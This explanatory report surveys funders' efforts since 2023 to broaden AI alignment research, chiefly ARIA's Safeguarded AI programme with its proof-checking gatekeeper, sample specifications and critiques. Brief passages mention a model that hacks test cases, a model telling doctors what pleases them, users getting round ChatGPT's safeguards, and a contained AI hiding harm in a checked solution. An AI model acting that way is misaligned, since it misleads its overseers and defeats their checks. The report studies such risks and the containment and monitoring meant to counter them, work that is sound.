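# Efforts by funders and programmes since 2023 to diversify AI alignment research

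## What does diversifying alignment research mean, and why did funders want it?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Paul Christiano, one of the field's best-known researchers, said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that an aligned AI is "trying to do what you want it to do". This definition covers a system's aims but not its competence. A medical model that tries to read a scan correctly but fails has a competence problem, while one that has learned to give whichever diagnosis pleases the doctor has an alignment problem, however well it reads scans. Alignment research deals with both today's models and future ones that may be far more capable. Much of the difficulty comes from the future models, because nobody can experiment on a system that does not exist yet.

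Since 2023, governments, foundations and fellowship programmes have funded alignment research outside the field's main line of work, which is experiments on current language models. Three of the largest efforts are Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA); the Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute; and Resolution, a nonprofit started in June 2026 for theory-led research. The people behind all three thought the field had neglected something important, but they disagreed about what it was.

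### Kinds of alignment research

The main line of work is prosaic alignment. Its practitioners assume that developers will build advanced AI much as they build today's models, and they mostly run experiments on those models. A typical question is whether a model learns to write working code or to rig the tests when developers reward it whenever its code passes them. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 "loves hacking test cases". A researcher can count how often this happens, change the training and count again.

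Theoretical alignment research seeks definitions, proofs or general explanations of why a system would be safe. One example is work on debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge who could not settle it alone. A theorist might prove that honest argument wins if both debaters play perfectly, but ordinary training might never bring them to that point. Resolution's founders count this among their open problems, because a safe equilibrium is useless if training cannot reach it.

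Agent foundations is the branch of theory furthest from current models. It is the mathematical and philosophical study of what goals, beliefs and decisions are for an idealised agent of any design. One of its questions is under what conditions an agent that can rewrite its own code will keep its original goals.

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a program that checks the proof, that a system meets a written specification. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the second thesis of ARIA's programme, gives the example of proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. A direct proof may be too difficult, but engineers have long proved stability indirectly by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity rather like energy that falls along every path the system can take. If such a function exists, the system is stable. Finding one can be very hard, but checking one is much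 easier, so an untrusted AI can search for the function and a small trusted program can check it.

The boundaries between these kinds of work are unclear. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, is mostly experimental and mostly concerns current models, which would make it prosaic. But John Wentworth, a theorist and harsh critic of prosaic work, does not usually count it as prosaic. Estimates of how narrow the field is depend on how people classify work like this.

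### Why the work gathered around language models

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, alignment researchers could try an idea on a capable system and have a result within days, while a theorist might wait years to learn whether a definition was right. Hiring also favoured quick experiments. The best evidence for this comes from MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. In early 2024 its staff interviewed 31 senior researchers, funders and other leading figures in AI safety. In their report, yams, Jones and colleagues (2024) sorted researchers into "Iterators", who run experiments quickly, "Connectors", who link theory to experiment and start new lines of work, and "Amplifiers", who manage and communicate.

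Safety teams at AI companies had a long backlog of experiments and wanted Iterators to clear it. Small nonprofits mostly existed to pursue one founder's idea and had little need for other people with ideas of their own. Funders of independent researchers wanted more proposals within a few established directions and fewer speculative new agendas. Universities were somewhat more interested in Connectors, but they too mainly wanted Iterators. These findings come from anonymous interviews that MATS blended into a consensus, and they indicate demand in one season but not the value of the research.

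It also mattered that Iterators were easier to judge than Connectors. Yams and colleagues observed that a selector can compare two Iterators by their papers, their code or their times on a programming test. Recognising a good Connector usually took several experts and weeks of conversation, and MATS's research phase lasted only ten weeks.

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, turned this into a general account of how the field narrowed. He imagined two newcomers. Alice works on getting a model to report what it knows, learns why the problem is hard, sees no way to make progress, and leaves for governance work. Bob works on debate, produces some toy results and feels that he is making progress, so he continues and funders keep paying him. If hundreds of people follow these paths, the field fills up with work on tractable problems, whether or not those problems matter. Wentworth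 called this "streetlighting", after the drunk who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. He assumed that most of the field was working on the wrong problems, which his model does not establish, and he granted that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

The decline of the older theoretical programme had also left a gap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had pioneered agent foundations and then more or less declared defeat. Someone MIRI had once supported recalled, in the discussion under *The Field of AI Alignment*, that many people took this as a verdict on every approach of that type. More recently, even some ambitious experimenters have moved towards work that gives quick feedback. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering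 of models in favour of problems on which it could measure progress.

This also happens outside alignment. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) reviews the economics of how technologies narrow and describes two forces that reinforce each other. Once a design leads, people build skills, tools and infrastructure around it, which makes it more attractive. Everyone benefits from having alternatives available, but the burden of developing them falls only on the researchers who do the work. The paper then measures the variety of topics in a large archive of AI preprints. It finds that variety had stagnated, and that work involving private companies was less varied and more influential than academic work. The data cover AI research as a whole and end before ChatGPT's release, so they make it plausible that the same forces narrow alignment research, but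 don't show that they do.

### Three things "diversify" can mean

Funders use "diversifying" to mean at least three changes. They may want the field to pursue more research questions, to bring in people from more disciplines, or to depend on more funders and institutions that make decisions independently.

A programme can diversify the field's disciplines, research questions or funders without diversifying the other two. If a foundation hires ten physicists to measure how often language models deceive their users, the field gains physicists but still studies the same questions. If the foundation instead pays its existing computer scientists to work on agent foundations, it broadens the questions without adding a discipline. And if five new foundations, each with its own board, all fund the deception measurements, the field is less vulnerable to one funder losing interest, but its research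 is no broader.

Real programmes mix these kinds of diversification. The Alignment Project sought both new questions and new disciplines. It arranged its research questions by academic discipline, so that a mathematician or an economist could go straight to the relevant part, and it invited proposals beyond its own list. It is less clear whether the project added independence. Its backers came from several countries and sectors, but they pooled their money in one fund, and they included ARIA, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, itself a developer of leading models. Resolution plans to study a wide range of research questions under directors with substantial autonomy. It also brought together people from two existing groups, the Security Institute's alignment team and the nonprofit Timaeus, which puts more ideas in one organisation.

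### The funders' reasons

ARIA's case began from the limits of testing. An evaluation puts a finite set of questions to a model and estimates how often the answers are unsafe. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, wanted a statement of a different form:

for every starting condition C in I, the chance of an unsafe outcome given C is at most p.

Here I is an infinite family of plausible conditions under which the system might operate, and p is a small probability fixed in advance. The words "for every" are important. An evaluation that turns up unsafe answers proves that there is a problem, but if it turns up none, it gives little assurance about prompts outside the test set or about the elaborate software that users later build around a model. Red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke bad behaviour, has the same gap and also takes a lot of human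 time.

Dalrymple then claimed that "very little R&D effort" was going into guarantees of this sort, even compared with AI safety as a whole, because most people thought them impossible or impractical. He gave no figure to support this. The claim also suited ARIA's remit, since the agency funds only programmes that are unlikely to succeed without it, and a director there has good reason to look for neglected ideas. He proposed a "gatekeeper", a system that would let an AI act only if a checked proof put an upper limit on the chance of harm.

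When Security Institute staff introduced the Alignment Project's research agenda, they wrote that they had deliberately chosen areas "that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". They acknowledged one source of bias, which was that some areas, especially debate, got more detail because the institute's own teams and collaborators had already worked on them. Opinions evidently differ on what is underrated, since Wentworth gave debate as his example of the easy work that crowds out other research.

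The founders of Resolution, a research organisation that receives funding, wrote that most safety research at AI companies had "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. They thought that a researcher who joined a company to try something else would struggle to avoid being drawn into urgent work on current systems. They were raising between $100 million and $150 million at the time, so they had a financial interest in making this argument. But Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution's research, knew AI companies first-hand from working at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind.

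The complaint rests on an argument about portfolios. Resolution's founders expect that any one of their bets could fail, and hope that a single success would give better grounds for confidence. Suppose, for illustration, that ten approaches each have a 5 per cent chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. But if all ten depend on the same assumption, such as that good behaviour in tests carries over to the real world, and succeed or fail together, the chance is still 5 per cent. The number of projects therefore matters less than whether they would fail for different reasons. Spreading people and money over ten approaches could also make each less likely to succeed. If it cuts each one's chance to half a per cent, the whole portfolio has about the same chance of producing a success as one well-funded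 approach.

### The case against, and the replies

This research may take too long to be useful. Resolution's own founders think that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, may come within a few years, and they call the difficulty of applying theory to the training of leading models by then "immense". Dalrymple described ARIA's research as a source of new options in three to ten years. By May 2026, Ammann was reporting that AI had advanced faster than the original plan assumed. If theory needs ten years and the decisive systems arrive in three, the money would have done more good funding experiments on the models that precede them.

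Resolution proposes to help theory catch up by automating it. Its founders point out that coding agents have improved rapidly since late 2025, and that AI has settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. They also argue that theory gains more from automation than experiment does. Automated researchers produce many plausible results that somebody has to sort, and they think proof is the better filter; in their words, "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". This is a reasonable bet, but coding agents speed up experiments too, so theory will catch up only if proof filters results as well as the founders think. They concede that choosing the right definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, that models still lag the best people at this kind of judgement, and that automation may not work in time.

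Employers' expectations give the reply some support. When MATS repeated its interviews in late 2025, with 23 people, demand still favoured Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. This is a forecast, and MATS had not formally checked how well its 2024 findings had held up.

Another objection concerns theory's record. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that "basically all deep learning progress has been empirical", often the product of crude hacks, and expected alignment to go the same way. Resolution's founders concede that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how deep learning works at the scale of the leading models. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, one critic blamed a lack of feedback, which can leave theorists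 producing elegant mathematics that never affects practice. The researcher Leo Gao drew a comparison with language processing, where an older school long insisted that neural networks missed the true essence of language, while the networks kept improving.

Defenders of theory can also appeal to history. Klinger and colleagues note that many of deep learning's central ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s and had to wait for the hardware of the 2010s. Gao himself recalled that academics disliked GPT-2 and that almost nobody noticed an early paper on how performance grows with scale, so fashion was a poor guide to their importance too. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. These examples are all successes, however, and ideas that waited for decades and came to nothing are harder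 to list. Waiting decades is also hard to reconcile with short timelines. Klinger and colleagues quote the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, who hoped that his own line of work would succeed as neural networks had, and thought it might take another couple of decades.

The better reply is that researchers can observe how a model behaves in situations they control, but they also need to know how it, or its successor, will behave in situations they do not. Resolution's founders want theory to supply reasons for expecting good behaviour to carry over. How much such theory is worth depends on how far one trusts experimental results to generalise, and well-informed people differ on this. Leike thinks that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a memo for Anthropic staff, rates most current models as pretty well aligned but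 still reaches the conclusion in its title.

Finally, neglected ideas may be neglected because they are bad. One reviewer of Wentworth's essay replied that much of what he called streetlighting was people correctly prioritising work where they could make progress. Dalrymple listed the doubts that kept others from pursuing quantitative guarantees: nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world; even if somebody could, training a system to meet the specification would be too expensive to be competitive; and even if the system were competitive, the economy would adopt mainstream AI anyway. He meant his programme to refute these claims, but a sceptic could see them as good reasons for the area's neglect.

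Klinger and colleagues cite an economic model by Daron Acemoglu that offers a partial answer. In the model, researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology even when society would do better to preserve an alternative. Under those conditions, researchers neglect some good ideas along with the bad ones, so a funder can learn very little about an idea's quality from how few people work on it. This justifies searching neglected areas, but a funder still needs some other way to tell a promising theory from a hopeless one before paying for it.

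Few people are available to work on even a well-chosen theory. The organisations that MATS interviewed in 2025 were held back by a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others, even when they had money. Resolution's founders admit that they may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same experienced people as other organisations, and that they do not plan to train beginners who need close mentoring. They hope to offset this by publishing openly, sharing tools with smaller organisations and perhaps passing on some of their funds.

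## How was ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme supposed to make AI safe?

ARIA started Safeguarded AI to show that engineers could prove an AI system safe for a particular job before letting it do that job. ARIA is a public agency that funds speculative research, and The Next Web (2024) described it as Britain's version of DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. Its programme directors have a lot of say over what it funds. Each picks a broad area, drafts a thesis about what research there could achieve, publishes it for criticism and then invites proposals. A programme must be unlikely to succeed without ARIA, and it must aim at a capability that would change people's view of what is possible and could bring very large social or economic returns.

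The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", who had co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin before turning to AI safety. He tested his research questions at a workshop in December 2023 and published his programme thesis in February 2024. Outside critics persuaded him to involve the technology's future users earlier than he had planned. In *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), ARIA promised £59 million over four years, and Dalrymple compared the assurances he wanted with those of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

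### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple's gatekeeper was a workflow that began with copies of an existing leading AI model. Engineers would train the copies further for different jobs. Some copies would help scientists build a world model, a mathematical description of the part of the world where the AI would operate. For a power grid, this would cover how electricity flows, how demand varies and how often equipment fails. One copy might extract equations from scientific papers while another fitted them to measurements. Each would propose changes to the world model, much as programmers propose changes to shared code, and people would review every change.

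Another copy would help the public and its representatives write a safety specification, a mathematical statement of which outcomes are unacceptable and how small their probability must be. Dalrymple wanted to limit the models that help draft it to roughly human ability. The AI that runs the grid and the AI that searches for proofs could be far more capable, because nobody would have to trust their outputs without checking them.

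Engineers would then train a system for the job, using methods that make proofs about its behaviour easier. Another AI would search for a proof that the system meets the specification in the modelled world. It would write out the proof as a certificate detailed enough for a much simpler program to check. If the check failed, engineers could feed the error or counterexample back into training. They would deploy the system only if the check passed.

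As with a Lyapunov function, checking the proof is much easier than finding it. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who made a similar proposal in *Provably safe systems* (2023), thought a checker could be a few hundred lines of human-written code. They argued that people need to understand only the specification and the checker, however complicated the AI and its proof are. In Dalrymple's version, people also have to understand the world model, which is much harder.

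### An average and a worst case

Dalrymple expressed the usual rule for releasing a model, after tests on a finite set of questions Q, roughly like this:

release if the average, over questions q in Q, of the chance that the answer to q is unsafe is at most p.

The gatekeeper's rule instead bounds the worst case by requiring that the chance of an unsafe outcome be at most p for every plausible starting condition.

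Suppose a grid controller works perfectly in 9,999 out of 10,000 equally likely situations and always causes a blackout in the remaining one. Its average failure rate is 0.01 per cent, so it passes the averaging rule if p is 0.1 per cent. It fails the gatekeeper's rule, because in one situation the chance of a blackout is 100 per cent. A test of 1,000 situations drawn at random would miss that one about nine times in ten. The difference matters most when somebody can choose the situation, since an attacker who discovers the one that causes a blackout can create it repeatedly.

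Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that testers had examined ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A million safe miles by a driverless car are better evidence of safety, but they support a low failure rate only while conditions stay the same. The rate may change if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

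### A specification worked through

Dalrymple's thesis contains a sample specification. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

P( for some person v: Harmed(v, AI, ω) and not Harmed(v, nothing, ω) ) < 1/10,000.

Here ω stands for everything uncertain, such as the weather and hidden faults in equipment. For each possible ω, the checker compares two runs of the world model, one with the AI in control and one in which the AI does nothing. The total probability of cases where at least one person harmed in the first run is unharmed in the second must be below 1 in 10,000.

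In an invented example, the northern half of a town gets its electricity from a wind farm, and the southern half gets it from the national grid through a transformer. One patient in each half depends on an electric ventilator at home. When very high wind forces the wind farm to shut down, an AI controller can send power from south to north. This puts extra load on the transformer, and if the transformer has a hidden fault, it will fail and the whole town will lose power. In the world model, the wind farm shuts down on 2 per cent of evenings and the transformer has a fault on 0.4 per cent, and the two are independent.

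| Evening | Chance | If the AI does nothing | If the AI is in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shutdown, no fault | 97.608% | No harm | No harm |
| Shutdown only | 1.992% | Harm to northern patient | No harm |
| Fault only | 0.392% | No harm | No harm |
| Shutdown and fault | 0.008% | Harm to northern patient | Harm to both patients |

Only the last row counts against the controller, because the southern patient would have been fine without the controller. That row's probability is 0.02 × 0.004 = 0.00008, or 0.8 in 10,000, so the controller passes.

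If the transformer had a fault on 0.6 per cent of evenings, the figure would be 1.2 in 10,000 and the controller would fail the test, even though it protects the northern patient on almost 2 per cent of evenings. The formula gives no credit for harm prevented, which is cautious, but people could reasonably disagree with that choice. The result also depends on what "doing nothing" means. If the town came to rely on the AI for its ordinary supply, switching it off would harm both patients every evening, so no failure of the AI could ever count against it.

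These figures are for one starting condition, say a demand of 50 megawatts. The proof has to establish the bound for every demand level in the plausible range, perhaps 30 to 50 megawatts, which contains infinitely many values. It can do this by dividing the range into a finite number of bands and bounding the worst case in each. Dalrymple wanted the programme's proof language to support this technique. Watching the real grid would be a poor substitute for a proof, because the dangerous combination should occur only once in 12,500 evenings, or about 34 years.

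### Tools, machine learning and applications

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas and aimed each at one of the three doubts about guarantees listed earlier.

The tools area, which Dalrymple called "scaffolding", was meant to address doubts about whether real-world safety could be specified. Its researchers would write software that lets experts who are not mathematicians build world models and specifications. Models from different fields had to fit together because actions in one field can cause harm in another. A lockdown during an epidemic, for example, changes demand on the power grid. Dalrymple asked for a common mathematical language that could express many existing kinds of model, from differential equations to Bayesian networks, because he did not want to decide in advance what a model could contain. The results would be open source, partly so that rival developers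 or governments could check one another's certificates.

Dalrymple planned to use the programme's machine learning area to address doubts that provably safe AI could compete on cost. He wanted a certified controller for a complex system, at least in simulation, that performed better than uncertified ones and coped better with mishaps. A single British institution would do this work under tight security, because a method for making AI obey any specification would also make it obey a malicious one. Ammann reported in 2026 that ARIA had moved this area's money into the tools.

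The applications area addressed the doubt about adoption, and would succeed if an organisation used a safeguarded system in its real operations. Dalrymple looked for problems that scientists already understood in principle, that were not too chaotic to predict, and where unreliability was holding back automation. Electricity was an obvious candidate, since balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3, according to ARIA.

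### Why developers might agree

Even a successful demonstration would do little good if developers who ignored it built powerful AI first. Dalrymple therefore modelled developers' choice as a game between two players, which could be companies or countries. Each decides whether to develop AI in the mainstream way or to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees.

Mainstream AI is worth 1 to the winner of the race and 0.1 to the loser, but it has a 50 per cent chance of an accident that leaves both with nothing. The safe route has a 0.6 per cent chance of an accident, and the winner shares nearly all the benefits. A player who takes the safe route alone has only a 5 per cent chance of winning.

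The safe route is costly because it yields only a fraction of AI's economic value for some years. After that, Dalrymple assumed, the safeguarded systems would have made the world resilient enough against rogue AI for everyone to use AI freely. He discounted future income at 5.33 per cent a year, and at that rate about 59 per cent of all future value lies beyond the tenth year. A player who gets only 17 per cent of AI's value for ten years therefore still keeps about 66 per cent of the total. The payoffs to one player are then:

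| | Other player chooses safe | Other player chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Chooses mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A player who expects the other to choose the safe route does best by choosing it too, since 0.66 is more than 0.51, but a player who expects the other to race does best by racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Either cooperation or a race can last once both sides expect it.

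Dalrymple thought people currently believed that a safe route would take about 30 years and meanwhile keep 3 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI, which would not make cooperation worthwhile. He hoped ARIA's demonstrations would change those beliefs to about 13 years and 6 per cent, which would make cooperation rational. His rough conditions were therefore that the route take less than 15 years and keep more than 5 per cent of that value.

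The argument depends heavily on the 50 per cent chance of an accident, which Dalrymple chose as the least confident estimate. If the chance is 10 per cent and nothing else changes, racing against a cooperative opponent has an expected payoff of about 0.89, and each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. So the developers who most need persuading, those who think mainstream AI is fairly safe, would reject the bargain.

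### A proof is only as good as its world model

In the example of the town, the world model treats shutdowns and transformer faults as unrelated, but a storm could cause both. Suppose the transformer has a fault on 5 per cent of the evenings when the wind farm shuts down. The southern patient then comes to harm on 10 in 10,000 evenings, which is ten times the limit. The proof contains no mistake, but it applies only to a town where storms do not damage transformers.

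The most common objection from the programme's critics is that somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson discussed the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had used formal methods to guarantee that its software was free of certain internal faults, but they had proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cited an analysis that attributed about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, and such proofs do not address the other 80 per cent. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, said in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that a world model does not solve the problem and that "you've just moved it around a bit".

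Researchers had seen the difficulty long before ARIA existed. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) contrasts ordinary software, which runs on a known machine, with AI systems, which operate in environments their designers only partly know. More accurate prediction does not remove the problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a literature survey, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because an error at any stage from observation to planning can lead to an unsafe decision.

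Dalrymple and colleagues proposed including uncertainty about the world model in the proof. In their simple case, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a system is provably safe in the model for n steps, then it is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This requires a very accurate model. For a controller that acts once an hour for a day, with ε at 0.1 per cent, the lower bound is 0.999²⁴, or about 97.6 per cent. That leaves a 2.4 per cent allowance for model error, more than 200 times the limit in the sample specification. To reduce the allowance to 1 in 10,000, ε would have to be about 4 in a million.

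Nora Ammann, who later succeeded Dalrymple as director, gave a more ambitious answer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing that a world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For example, it might establish that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Specialists call this a sound overapproximation. In the town, a careful modeller who did not know how shutdowns and faults were related could assume only that they coincide on at most 0.4 per cent of evenings, or 40 in 10,000, since faults are no more common than that. In that worst case the proof fails, and the engineers have to change the controller. This caution would protect the town against the storm, but it would also block the controller in a town where the two events were independent. It also works only if the modeller has thought of transformer faults.

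Ammann also proposed monitoring the system in use. If observations depart from the world model's predictions, a simpler backup controller takes over. Engineers then need to prove only that the advanced controller stays in states from which the backup can recover, and they can check this a couple of steps ahead. Commenting on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea that "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee!" This is a little unfair, since an engineer can want both a proof and a check on its assumptions. But the need for a check does show that the proof is not enough. The backup also helps only if problems develop slowly enough for it to take over.

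Dalrymple and colleagues also argued that an AI that can reliably carry out dangerous plans must predict the world well, so good enough world models must be possible. This is their weakest reply, because a dangerous AI needs to find only one way of doing harm, while a proof of safety has to cover all of them, and the AI's knowledge may be in a form that no human can audit. Their much stronger reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and theirs at least writes them down. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction but calls them "challenging to construct".

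Ammann expected AI assistants to draft models and find gaps in them, with people checking the results. Dickson accepted that AI would help find proofs, but thought modelling and specification were harder and that AI good enough to do them might arrive too late to be useful. AI has since become very good at proofs, so this disagreement is now mostly about modelling.

### Which dangers a gatekeeper could cover

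Living things are especially hard to model. Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested that machines for making DNA should require proof that each sequence is safe. Dickson replied that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, leading researchers had managed to simulate only 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell. Ammann answered that it would be enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. This check is far easier, though still beyond current methods, and it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. It would also miss other routes to harm that Dickson mentioned, such as somebody inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

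Ammann accepted that the approach does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. It suits well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cite such closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that they are needed. Ammann's best reply was that secure software and infrastructure would limit the damage that a rogue AI could do anywhere. That would be valuable, but it differs from alignment in the usual sense because, as Ammann said, the approach contains a powerful AI without trying to change its goals.

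A contained AI might still hide something harmful in a solution that passes every check. Ammann suggested also requiring a proof that no other solution meets the specification. The AI could then choose only whether to supply the solution, which would limit its influence over the world to at most one bit. However, few practical tasks have only one acceptable solution, and a commenter asked what share of economically valuable work would qualify.

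Hatfield-Dodds pointed out that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too big for existing verification tools. Dalrymple's design partly avoids this problem, because engineers can instead verify a small specialised controller, or check each action before the system takes it. In a revision later in 2024, Dalrymple also accepted some weaker guarantees, including estimates that are certain to be right only in the limit of unlimited computing. After any finite run, such an estimate could still miss a failure.

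Verification also has a theoretical limit. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that some cases contain too much information for a given sound proof system to certify, however much computing power is available. Engineers can reduce the effect of this limit by choosing what they build and discarding any controller they cannot certify.

Much of the dispute concerns the lack of a working example. Dickson wrote in 2024 that no engineered system had the kind of proof of safe physical behaviour that the advocates wanted. Ammann thought the approach already had useful applications in passenger aviation and railways. Hatfield-Dodds had attended the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* took shape and had turned down co-authorship. He called the whole agenda "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration project that proved him wrong.

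## What did ARIA fund, and why did it change course?

ARIA has been running Safeguarded AI since mid-2024 and plans to finish at the end of 2027. Partway through, it cancelled an £18 million grant for machine learning, dropped the second phase of its applications work and turned to cybersecurity. It still funds mathematics and formal verification, but not the machine learning that would have used them to build a gatekeeper.

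### Where the £59 million went

ARIA invited proposals separately for each part of the programme. The table sets its plans beside what it went on to do.

| Area | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Up to £3.5m for the first year; 10 to 16 awards | 22 projects |
| Tools and interfaces | £14.2m; three to six teams | Budget committed by May 2026 |
| Social integration | Teams from economics, law, politics and social science | Six teams |
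| Machine learning | £18m to one nonprofit | Cancelled; money moved to theory and tools |
| Applications | Pilot projects, then a second phase | Nine pilots; second phase dropped |
| Cybersecurity (added in 2026) | £20m; three to six building teams and one testing team | Eight projects, £22m |

Only the £22 million is a total for projects that ARIA had already chosen. The other amounts are budgets from calls for proposals. The first year of theory projects, the tools call, the £18 million and the cybersecurity awards add up to £57.7 million. That would leave £1.3 million of the programme's total for six social integration teams, nine pilots and all theory projects after the first year, which is implausibly little. Either ARIA spent less than it planned on some calls or it has added money to the programme.

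The tools budget was for software developers who would turn the theorists' definitions into a working platform. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, which advertises public research funding, ARIA offered to fund the platform for 27 months and its user interfaces for 30, with a decision after 12 months on whether to continue. By 2026 the plans had grown, and Ammann wanted a database that would let many AI agents work at once, each on its own copy, and would accept a theorem only with a checked proof.

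The six social integration teams worked on who decides what counts as safe enough, a question that proofs cannot settle. ARIA funded Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI to work on AI that follows the law, and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation to work on public deliberation about specifications. Markus Brill, at the University of Warwick, worked on how to combine different people's safety preferences. Suppose three groups want to limit the yearly chance of a blackout to 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The average is about 1 in 2,700, but the first group can raise it to about 1 in 30 by pretending to accept 1 in 10. The median stays at 1 in 10,000 either way, so it resists exaggeration better, but it also ignores how strongly the most cautious group feels.

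ARIA began its work on applications with pilots in which teams would learn what potential customers needed, look for data and design tests. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that there were nine teams, two led from Oxford. A team led by the start-up HASH studied pharmaceutical supply chains. It interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models and identified uses for safeguarded AI that it considered promising. This was useful preparation, but still far from a certified system running a real supply chain.

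### The theory projects

ARIA asked its theorists to jointly produce "a dissertation-length definition" of the languages in which people and AI systems would write world models, specifications, neural controllers and proof certificates. The definition had to cover both syntax (which statements are well formed) and semantics (what each statement means about the world).

This takes new mathematics. In a language that allowed only exact probabilities, the modeller in the earlier town example would have to invent a figure for how often shutdowns and faults coincide. ARIA wanted a language that could also express "somewhere between 0 and 40 in 10,000", and could combine such a range with exact probabilities, continuous quantities such as voltage, and the discrete steps of a computer program.

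Judging by their titles, nine of the 22 projects were mainly about category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes things by the relationships between them and how those relationships combine. Their leaders included Sam Staton at Oxford and David Jaz Myers at Topos Research UK. Another five were mainly about verification or automated reasoning, including those led by Alessandro Abate at Oxford and Radu Calinescu at York. Three, including one led by Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey, developed logics or related formal languages for quantities and probabilities. The remaining five included Fernando Rosas's project on computational mechanics, a theory of the internal states a system needs in order to predict a sequence, and Vanessa Kosoy's project on learning theory, which was the closest of the 22 to agent foundations. The groups overlap, since several of the category theorists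 were also working on probability.

University researchers led 16 of the projects, three of them at Oxford and three outside Britain, in Pisa and Tallinn. Two independent researchers and four small organisations led the rest. Few of the leaders came from the usual alignment organisations, so ARIA widened the range of disciplines. But it was partly paying for more of the kind of work these researchers already did. Abate and Mirco Giacobbe, who each led a project, had published together in 2021, three years before the programme began, on neural networks that learn Lyapunov functions.

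Giacobbe's project at the University of Birmingham was on supermartingale certificates, which do for random systems roughly what Lyapunov functions do for predictable ones. Suppose a hospital's stock of a medicine goes up by one box each week with probability 2/3 and down by one box with probability 1/3. Give a stock of n boxes the score 2⁻ⁿ, so that an empty cupboard scores 1. The expected score next week is

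(2/3) × 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ + (1/3) × 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ = 2⁻ⁿ,

which is the same as this week's score. Mathematicians call a score that never rises on average a supermartingale. If it also can't be negative, the chance that it ever reaches 1 is no more than its starting value. A hospital that starts with 14 boxes therefore has at most a 1 in 16,384 chance of ever running out, which is within the limit of 1 in 10,000 in Dalrymple's sample specification. A checker needs to confirm only one equation, whereas no simulation could cover an unlimited number of weeks.

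Real systems rarely have such a simple score, so researchers train a neural network to find one and then check the result. Giacobbe's project aimed to produce certificates for requirements written in temporal logic, a language for describing the order of events. One such requirement is that whenever the stock falls below five boxes, a delivery must arrive before it reaches zero.

Myers and Matteo Capucci, an independent researcher, led separate projects on how systems combine. This matters because a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. Suppose a power grid has two connected halves, and each half keeps 50% of its own voltage error from one minute to the next and picks up 30% of the other's. If both errors are at most 1 unit now, each will be at most 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 units a minute later, and the disturbance will die away. If each half instead picks up 60% of the other's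 error, the limit becomes 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 units, and errors in the same direction will grow, even though each half would be stable alone.

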